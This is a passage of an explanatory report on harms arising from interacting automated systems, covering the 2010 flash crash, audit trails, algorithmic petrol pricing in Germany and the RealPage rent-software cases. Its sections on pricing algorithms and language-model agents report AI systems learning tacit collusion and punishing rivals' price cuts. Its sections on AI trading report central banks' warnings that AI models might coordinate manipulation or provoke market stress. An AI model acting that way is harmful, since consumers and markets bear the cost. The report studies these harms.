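The E-mini and the shares in the S&P 500 are linked by arbitrage, in which traders buy whichever of two equivalent things is cheaper and sell the other. As the E-mini fell, arbitrageurs bought it and sold funds and shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. Many firms trading there used other automated systems, which were programmed to pause when prices moved too far or losses reached a limit, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong. Pausing is a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms pause within the same few minutes, hardly any buyers remain.

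Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, fell by 36% at its lowest point. Berman noted that it had been down 23% in the minute before, and that buyers across the whole market had not put up $25 million for its shares at that discount. Some orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms had posted only because exchange rules required them to quote something. Shares in sound companies traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

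That evening the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel every trade made at a price more than 60% away from the security's price at 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Anyone who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because a 50% drop did not meet the cut-off.

### Why the investigation took almost five months

No firm had a duty to report the crash as an event. The regulators had to ask for the records, and gathering them took longer when more places kept them. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC assembled its data within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own formats and conventions. Berman described a dedicated team that started collecting in June and did not have everything in one database until mid-August.

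Existing records had gaps that no amount of effort could fill. In the rule that later created a single record, the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the agency went through them:

- The system that identified brokers' customers covered completed trades only and left out orders that somebody had cancelled or changed. It gave the date of a trade without the time.
- The exchanges' own records usually named the broker without the customer, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers.
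- When one broker recorded sending an order and the next had no record of receiving it, neither firm corrected the mismatch.

The last gap matters most for interaction harms because it lies between one company's records and another's. FINRA ran over 40 billion checks a day on its members' records, but members had to correct only contradictions within their own files. In the winter of 2011 to 2012, about 0.5% of each day's events stayed unmatched. That share is small, but investigators can't assume that the unmatched events are typical.

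SEC staff could not accurately rebuild the full list of buy and sell orders for shares on 6 May. They used totals by the minute instead, after people in the industry warned them that clocks and delays made a reconstruction to the millisecond impossible. These totals were detailed enough to show that buyers disappeared from the E-mini first and from individual shares afterwards, which ruled out the idea that trouble on the stock exchanges had started the fall.

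Records could show that firms had stopped buying, but not why. To find out, teams of 20 or more SEC staff spent the summer interviewing traders, brokers and exchanges, with three or four interviews a day at the peak. The firms described hitting their own risk limits and not knowing whether the prices on their screens were real. The staff had expected to hear about technical differences between exchanges.

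During the delay, according to The Fiscal Times, the heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq blamed each other on television, and the SEC lacked the information to settle the dispute. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said its inability to easily reconstruct trading was "not acceptable to me".

### Who or what caused it

Waddell & Reed was the obvious suspect, and the CFTC had found its sale within 12 days. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said in its defence that it accounted for only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. This is true, but the day's volume is the wrong comparison because much of it was the same contracts being resold. At 2:40 the whole market had offers to buy only 15,000 contracts, and by 2:45 the firm had sold about 35,000.

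The timing of the sales is a better defence of the program. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or roughly 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. Its selling therefore can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself, and its effect must have depended on what the other participants were doing.

The order records and interviews provide strong evidence that buyers disappeared. Offers to buy had already halved by mid-afternoon, before the sale began. But the withdrawal is an incomplete explanation, because the firms that withdrew were reacting to a fall that had already started. It explains why individual shares reached a penny much better than it explains why the E-mini fell.

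High-frequency traders attracted the most public anger. In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. When prices fell, these 16 bought and sold in the same way as on the calm days and kept their holdings just as small.

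This result counts against both the theory that these firms changed their trading in ways that hurt the market and the hope that they would support prices in a crisis. It is especially instructive for interaction harms. Behaviour that had been harmless from Monday to Wednesday became part of a crash on Thursday because something else in the market had changed. A regulator who examined one of the 16 programs for a fault would have found it trading as it had on the earlier days.

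The share data support the same conclusion. According to Berman, 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value of shares traded that day, about their usual proportion. They accepted other traders' offers about as often as they made their own. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, they became net sellers, roughly in line with everyone else. Berman concluded that they had joined the wave of selling as prices fell but had not directly caused it.

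Others blamed technical delays. Prices from the New York Stock Exchange reached the shared public data feed late, and the data company Nanex argued that some traders had flooded the exchanges with orders to slow down their rivals. Most of the firms that withdrew told the SEC that late data had not been a problem for trading individual shares, since they bought price data directly from the exchanges. These firms had some interest in presenting their systems as sound. Still, delays are unlikely to have been the main cause, because the fall began in a futures market that does not use the public feed. Late prices probably made the fall worse by adding to the doubt about whether it was real.

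In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see more sellers than there are. The CFTC's complaint described a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than two hours. Its orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement.

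Sarao's guilt does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. But his false offers to sell could well have pushed prices down and discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, when buy orders were thinning. *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever*, an opinion piece in WatersTechnology, pointed to thorough studies that found no evidence that Sarao was the sole cause, and suggested that people wanted a scapegoat. It is defensible to say that Sarao contributed to the crash, but too strong to say that he caused it.

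The joint report of 2010 doesn't mention Sarao, although the futures exchange had the evidence. Gulf Times quoted the exchange's chairman, Terrence Duffy, as saying that it kept a complete audit trail of every message, order and trade. The authorities acted only after a whistleblower had analysed the orders and alerted them. An SEC commissioner, Michael Piwowar, called for an inquiry into whether the agencies had botched the original analysis. Investigators had the records they needed to detect Sarao's pattern of orders, but missed it because they had concentrated on who traded rather than on who placed orders and withdrew them.

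### How several explanations can be true at once

Accounts of the crash disagree partly because they address different questions. The large sale helps explain why the E-mini fell so fast. The pauses at trading firms explain why some shares had almost no buyers left, and stub quotes explain why those shares then traded at a penny rather than, say, half their usual price.

Even for a single question, several causes can each deserve most of the blame. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large sale in a market full of buyers lowers prices by 1%, that a shortage of buyers without a large sale also lowers them by 1%, and that the two together lower them by 5%. With neither, prices do not change. The interaction contrast is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 points. Without the large sale, the fall would have been 4 points smaller, so the seller seems responsible for 80% of it. The same is true of the shortage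 of buyers, so the firms that withdrew also seem responsible for 80%. The shares add up to 160% because the 3 points of interaction count in full for each party. These figures do not show which party "really" caused the crash, and each can honestly say that its own conduct would have done little harm in a normal market.

Nobody knows the real figures, because investigators could not rerun the afternoon without the large sale or without the high-frequency traders, as researchers now try to do with groups of AI agents. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, summed up the joint report as showing that "there was no one culprit". That is a fair reading as long as it is not taken to mean that every suspected cause mattered equally.

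### The Treasury market in October 2014

A similar event in the market for US government bonds left investigators without even a prominent suspect. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and went back up, with no news to explain it. A falling yield means a rising price, so the fall reflected a rush to buy. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The daily range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all after major policy announcements.

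Nine months after the sharp swings in US Treasury prices on 15 October 2014, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report that named no single cause. Weak retail figures earlier that morning had led many investors to abandon bets on rising yields. Banks that normally act as dealers then pulled back, while fast automated firms kept trading and increased their share of the volume, much of it in very small orders. The market kept working throughout, and prices moved in small steps, without the sudden gaps seen in the 2010 crash.

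The two episodes had the same features, except that only the 2010 crash involved a large order. The 2010 report may have been clearer partly because investigators could start from one visible seller. If an official form had required "the cause" of the 2014 episode, investigators would have had to leave it blank or guess. The 2014 investigation also exposed another gap in the records, since no regulator routinely collected data on Treasury bond trades. Brokers have had to report these trades to FINRA since July 2017.

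### Limits on prices and notices from exchanges

The quickest remedy did not depend on knowing what caused the crash. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Since 2013, a more refined system called limit up-limit down has prevented trades outside a moving band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large shares, the band is 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. This addresses the problem of firms each pausing at different times, which Berman compared to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. Exchange rules have also prohibited stub quotes since late 2010.

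Safeguards can interact too. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall in prices when the market opened set off 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. A fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds aren't trading, so pauses in shares probably made the swings in fund prices worse, and those swings caused more pauses.

The SEC created a duty to report in 2014 with Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses, the largest private trading venues and a few other operators of central market systems. They must notify the SEC immediately when one of their important systems suffers a disruption, an intrusion or a failure to comply with the rules. They must then send a written notice within 24 hours and a final report once the matter is resolved. Disruptions with little or no effect go into a quarterly summary instead.

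Had this regulation been in force on 6 May 2010, it would have covered only part of the event. The delayed prices from the New York Stock Exchange would probably have required a notice. The loop between the large sale and the high-frequency traders would not, because the futures exchange is outside the SEC's rule and its systems worked as designed. Fund managers and most trading firms have no duties under the regulation. The SEC proposed in 2023 to include the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even with that wider scope, the regulation would miss a crash in which every operator's systems work, because the duty to notify depends on a fault in one operator's systems.

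### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most ambitious response was a single record of every order for US shares and options, from its origin through each change to its execution or cancellation. The SEC proposed this Consolidated Audit Trail in May 2010 and adopted it in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020. It gives each customer one identifier across all brokers, requires synchronised clocks, and links the stages of an order as it passes between firms. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so the trail helps investigators after a crash but can't stop one in progress.

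Berman said in October 2010 that with such a record he could have given his speech a few months earlier. That seems right for the work on shares, which took up the summer. But the crash began in futures, which are outside the SEC's authority and aren't included in the trail. Investigators would still have to combine the records of two agencies to see the whole loop.

The audit trail has cost less than the SEC first estimated, but more than the industry wants to pay. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* gives the early official estimate for a version with instant reporting as about $4 billion to build and $2.1 billion a year to run. By 2025 the system was still incomplete and had cost more than $500 million to build, according to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, which put the running costs at nearly $200 million a year. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy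 After Citadel Win* (2025) put the annual cost at $250 million.

Who should pay for the consolidated audit trail has been disputed in court for years. A 2023 SEC order allowed the exchanges to pass the whole cost to brokers and their customers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the order down as arbitrary. The ruling left the trail itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The same two parties have since challenged a later SEC order in the same court, and Berry and Coleman's *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2026) supports them.

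A separate lawsuit, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges the data collection. *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which opposes the audit trail, calls it the largest government-mandated mass collection of personal financial data in American history. It objects that Congress never authorised the collection and that hackers could steal the data. The worry about theft is reasonable for any database of this size. The SEC's case for customer identifiers is also strong, since without them nobody can tell that orders through five brokers come from one person. Most of these links can be made with a code instead of a name. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, and investigators who need a name can ask the broker.

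In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the consolidated audit trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would take ownership from 29 exchanges and associations, Congress would fund the trail, and firms would report substantially the same data as now. The proposal would also repeal the 2012 rule. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the securities industry's main trade group supports the proposal. The exchanges remain responsible for the trail until the SEC adopts a final rule. Public funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but the trail would depend on the money Congress grants each year, and the challenge over personal data would remain.

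### AI systems that trade

Central banks now worry that AI could produce similar loops. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had said in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on strategies that amount to coordinated manipulation, feeding bubbles and crashes. In November 2025 another governor, Lisa Cook, cited theoretical studies in which trading algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to.

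These warnings rest mostly on theory and simulation. The crash supports the general concern, since much simpler programs produced a loop that none of their owners intended. It gives less support to the idea that similarity between systems is the main danger. The large seller's program and the high-frequency traders' programs had different aims, and the loop arose because the seller's program measured trading volume that the traders' programs were creating.

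Authorities know little about how much trading AI does. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators of the largest economies, found in October 2025 that most of these regulators were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. Order records could help if they identify the system behind each order. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision and which one executed it. A customer identifier like the one in the American audit trail lets investigators trace an order to a firm, but that firm may run hundreds of models and change them every week.

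## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists used the prices of German petrol stations to find a harm that drivers had been paying for without noticing. The flash crash, by contrast, was plain to everyone before investigators used order records to explain it. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that the software raised margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) at stations with local rivals but not at stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

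### A public record of every price

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change "in real time" to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority. The authorities were worried about high prices and tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices up without agreeing to. The unit passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and navigation systems so drivers can find the cheapest station nearby. It covers around 15,000 stations, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*.

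The stations have to report price changes, but not harms. Nobody had to tell the authority that margins were rising or that a station had installed new software.

Competitors can read the same data. A Bundestag paper assumes that oil companies of every size, down to single stations, use the data, and notes that some openly say they do. Pricing software can therefore train on years of rivals' prices and react to each new one almost immediately. Making the data available was meant to curb collusion but may have made it easier. The economists could not have done their study without the data.

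### Inferring which stations had the software

No public register shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. Software makers advertise rapid and continuous reactions to the market, and the team chose four markers of such behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
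- how quickly it responds when a competitor changes a price
- how strongly its prices react to jumps in the price of crude oil
- how strongly they react to local weather.

For each station and each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if its turning points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion. Most turning points came in the summer of 2017, when software makers were advertising their products as widely available in Germany.

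Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because an ambitious manager might install the software and also raise margins in other ways. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, using that share as an instrumental variable. Head offices have subsidised new technology before, such as electronic payment, so a station is more likely to adopt when its brand does, whatever its own manager is like. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

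This technique works only if a head office that promotes the software doesn't also change something else that affects margins. It might, for instance, adopt a new brand-wide pricing policy in the same summer. But a policy of simply charging more should also have raised margins at stations without local rivals, and theirs did not rise.

### One adopter or all

The comparison most relevant to interaction harms is between small markets with different numbers of adopters.

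| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopts |

Clark and Ershov give the figure of almost 40%, but MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the pattern.

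These results give all four numbers needed to calculate the interaction contrast for a market with two stations. If the margin without any software is 100, it stays at about 100 when either station adopts the software and rises to almost 140 when both do. The contrast is therefore about 140 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 40, or 30 with the lower figure, and practically the whole effect comes from the combination. The software was also acceptable alone in two senses, since it did not raise margins at a station without rivals or at a station whose rivals didn't use it.

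Few interaction harms outside a laboratory have come this close to direct measurement. The study falls short because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, and because stations chose whether to adopt it instead of being assigned it at random.

Individual drivers could hardly have noticed the increase in margins. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Pump prices often move by more than 3.2 cents a litre in a day.

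The stations' behaviour suggests how margins rose. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to follow a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the algorithms. They concluded that the algorithms had gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

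### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Undercutting is profitable only if the rival is slow to react. In an invented example, two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts earns €1,300 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn €700 a day during a five-day price war. If the rival takes a week to respond, the undercutter gains €2,100 and then loses €1,500, so undercutting is worth it. If the rival responds within an hour, the undercutter gains at most €12.50 and still loses €1,500.

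A person can work this out in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs would learn it by trial and error. In their main simulation, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time, then see each other's price and collect their profits. If each seller chose the most profitable price given the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs aren't given either figure, can't exchange messages, and are set only to maximise their own long-run profit.

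They use a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices in the previous period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries is an estimate of long-run profit, and the program corrects one entry after every period:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

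Here α sets how fast the program learns, and 0.95 is the weight it gives to the future. At first the program mostly picks prices at random, then it picks the price with the best estimate more and more often.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as the profit gain, the share of the distance from competitive to monopoly profit that the programs cover:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

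The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. In the main example it was 85%, for a profit of about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. The gain shrank with more sellers, to 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices might only show that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the researchers waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period. Both stayed below their old prices for a few more periods, then gradually returned to them. The undercutter usually ended up worse off than if it had kept its price. Nobody had programmed this punishment or the return to high prices, and neither would make sense for a program that had failed to find the competitive price.

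### Language models as pricing agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in the same kind of market but replaced the learning programs with GPT-4, a language model. Each agent saw past prices and its own profits, wrote notes for its later self, and then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices settled above the competitive level within runs of only 300 periods.

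The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version warned the agent against actions that undermine profitability, and another reminded it that undercutting its competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones. The researchers examined the agents' notes and found that this was partly because the agents wanted to avoid price wars. A compliance officer would probably see nothing wrong with the first instruction, since any shop owner might say the same to a new employee.

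GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later work studies more complicated markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models with lasting memory sold several products and divided them among themselves without exchanging messages. The paper aims to replicate that result. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and their sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so customers lost out although nobody had agreed on anything. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion between sellers that run different language models, which is closer to a market where each firm picks its own model supplier.

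Learning algorithms don't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) uses simulations and Amazon data to study sellers that choose both a price and an advertising bid. When searching takes customers a lot of time or effort, the algorithms can settle on prices below the competitive level, because they also learn to bid less for advertisements, which lowers the sellers' costs. Petrol stations don't bid against each other for places in search results, so this result is a reason not to generalise from petrol to other markets, but it doesn't cast doubt on the German findings.

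### Objections to the German findings

The researchers had no list of adopters. With four markers and three years of prices, some stations will have two turning points close together by chance and be misclassified as adopters. If these errors are random, they make the estimated effect too small, because the group of adopters then includes stations without the software. Errors that depend on local competition would be more serious. For example, two neighbouring stations might end a price war and both change how often they adjust prices. The researchers would then record two adopters and a rise in margins, even though neither station used the software.

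The timing makes this unlikely as a general explanation, since there is no reason for price wars all over Germany to end in the same summer. The 2021 draft also found the same pattern in two-station markets, even though it used three markers, one of which was not among the final four, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters instead of 20%. Direct records of adoption would still be better evidence than any refinement of the markers.

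A second criticism concerns the laboratory evidence. With mid-range settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods on average to stabilise. By early 2026, German stations changed prices 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundestag's *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (2026). Even at that pace, 850,000 price changes would take more than a century, but margins in Germany rose after about a year.

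The stations' software therefore can't have been plain Q-learning from a blank table. Clark and Ershov point out that commercial products train on historical data before they set any prices, which could shorten the process greatly. Language models begin with general knowledge about price wars, and the 300 periods in the experiment by Fish and colleagues would take two weeks at 22 price changes a day. The simulations show that algorithms can reach high prices without communicating, but are a poor guide to how long that takes.

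The most interesting alternative explanation involves no collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, observed that some online retailers change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. Suppose one shop sets its prices once a week and another matches any cut within the hour. If the slow shop cuts its price, it attracts extra customers for up to an hour, then earns less on every sale for the rest of the week. It does better to keep its price high. The fast shop can then charge slightly less and still stay above the competitive level, without either shop punishing the other or learning anything.

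A difference in speed alone doesn't explain the German data well. A market with one adopter has a fast station and a slow one, so margins should have risen there, but they did not. Faster pricing should also have raised margins at once, not after a year. But Brown and MacKay's model also covers competitors that both use simple rules based on each other's prices. Two stations whose software automatically matched every price cut could have ended up with high margins without any learning. The year's delay might then reflect only the time managers took to trust the software and stop overriding it.

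Learned collusion is a plausible explanation, but not an established one. Drivers pay more and the harm is an interaction harm whether the algorithms learned to collude or followed rules their makers had written. The distinction matters for attribution because it determines whether an authority would have to examine what the algorithms had learned or the rules their makers had written.

### Why outsiders found it

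A station that adopted the software could see its margin rise, but it had no reason to regard this as a problem, because the software was sold as a way to raise profits. The software maker would have seen satisfied customers. Clark and Ershov note that the average increase of 15% is in line with what such companies claim for their products elsewhere.

Neither a station nor a software maker could have identified the harm from its own records. A station doesn't know its rival's margin or whether the rival uses pricing software. A software maker that supplied both stations in a town would know more, but it would have no customer records from towns where no station had adopted the software, so it could not tell better pricing from weaker competition. Identifying the harm required comparing prices from all the stations, including those that had never bought the software, and these prices were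 public by law.

Detection was not fast, even though the data were public throughout. The margins rose around 2018, and the researchers were presenting their results by 2020. Somebody first had to suspect an effect and work out which stations had adopted the software.

Outsiders can work much faster when they know what to look for and when it started. Since 1 April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may lower them at any time. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, evaluated the rule within the same month using the official price data and found that petrol margins had risen by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The estimate covers only a few days on either side of the change, during an energy crisis, so the effect may not last. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol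 stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that by mid-May a consumer service had used the same data to find that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the rule.

Price data are much less useful for attribution. They identify the stations but not the software, so the researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, its software could have coordinated their prices using data from both, but if they had different suppliers, two independent products must have adapted to each other. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

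Harrington proposes a test for whether firms agreed to adopt an outside developer's software. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if they agreed, but not if each decided independently. The German margins resemble the pattern expected from an agreement, but algorithms that learned to follow each other's cuts could produce it without one. In most countries a firm that decides by itself to use pricing software breaks no competition law, because authorities look for communication between competitors. Even a station that understood what was happening would therefore have had no offence to report.

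Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software at petrol stations. This would show which stations use the software, which currently has to be inferred, and who supplies them. They also suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The simulated competitors would have to run pricing software too, since German stations that used it did not raise their margins when their rivals had none.

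## Rent and hotel pricing software in court

Charging high prices is rarely illegal under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, but without reaching an agreement. Both rules require some contact or understanding between the companies. A company that watches its rivals and matches their prices breaks neither rule, even if it expects them to do the same and customers pay more. The German petrol stations may therefore have broken no law.

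Most American cases about pricing software allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the software supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. Contracts between the hub and the spokes are ordinary business, so the plaintiffs also have to show a "rim", an understanding among the competing customers. If they prove that the competitors agreed to fix prices, they don't need to prove that prices rose.

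### What RealPage did with landlords' data

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords. The data came from the programs landlords use to manage leases and accounts, and included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

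RealPage used competitors' data to train models that predicted how likely a person was to apply for an apartment and how likely a tenant was to renew. When a landlord asked for a price, the software applied these models to the landlord's building and used competitors' data again to recommend a rent.

A landlord with ten empty apartments can look up the rents that rivals advertise, but not whether anyone is signing at those rents. Pooled private data can show this. If the rivals' buildings are nearly full, the landlord has little need to offer a discount. But the landlord would have reason to lower the rent if rivals were struggling to find tenants, so pooling data does not push rents up in every market.

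The government's complaint also covered "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's normal result in ways that tended to raise rents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software can raise a rent by up to 5% at a time but lower it by only 2%. If the market rises by 5% and then falls by 5%, a rent of $2,000 rises to $2,100 and then falls only to $2,058, while the market rent falls to $1,995. A landlord who was alone in using this software would lose tenants to cheaper buildings nearby, but if every building nearby used it, tenants would have no cheaper one to move to.

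The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They claimed that the companies had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and use RealPage's software to align their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that a competitor could not match its data without making similar agreements with landlords.

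The complaint contained a kind of evidence that nobody has found for the German petrol stations. According to the complaint, RealPage and landlords had both described what the software did with the saying that a rising tide raises all ships, and landlords had discussed pricing strategies with one another at meetings that RealPage hosted for its customers. If true, this suggests that they understood the joint effect they benefited from.

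The RealPage case became prominent after the news organisation ProPublica investigated the company's rent-pricing software in October 2022. Renters then sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage was much better placed to detect a joint effect than any petrol station, because it had records from many competing landlords, but neither it nor the landlords had a duty to report rising rents.

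### The RealPage settlement and what remains in court

The government and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. The Justice Department summarised the terms in a press release, and the longer court filing explains them.

| Practice | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in force |
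| Local models | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Guardrails | Limits on increases and decreases must be equal, and each landlord sets its own |
| Accepting a recommendation | RealPage may not hinder landlords from rejecting it, and each landlord sets its own conditions for automatic acceptance |
| Surveys and meetings | No new surveys to collect rivals' private data, and no discussion of pricing strategies |
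| Oversight | A court-appointed monitor for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months |

As one exception, RealPage may use another owner's data for a building with less than two years of records if the building's owner has no comparable building, but the data must come from a different urban area.

RealPage must also help the government in its case against the remaining landlords. The company admitted nothing, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) notes that the parties agreed to it without a trial. In RealPage's announcement, a lawyer denied any wrongdoing and welcomed the government's willingness to "bless the legality" of the company's product changes. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the deal a green light for algorithmic price-fixing.

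That criticism goes too far, because the settlement ends the use of rivals' current private data and the lopsided guardrails. But it still lets the software use public data. German petrol stations had only their rivals' public prices, and their margins still rose. Two landlords' programs could adapt to each other's advertised rents while complying with every term in the table.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Courthouse News reports that the court also approved a settlement with Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 apartments. In July the department filed a similar agreement with another landlord, Willow Bridge (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026).

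Other claims continue. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that ten states had not joined the federal settlement with RealPage. In September 2026, a group of states disputed the company's argument that this settlement had made their own claims pointless (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

In the renters' own case, a Tennessee court had approved nearly $360 million in settlements by mid-October 2026. Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* describes these as settlements with landlords. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that another possible settlement was still under negotiation that month and that the judge agreed to consider objections from state attorneys general. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords was due to go before a jury in March 2027,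 but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the date. None of the settlements establishes whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

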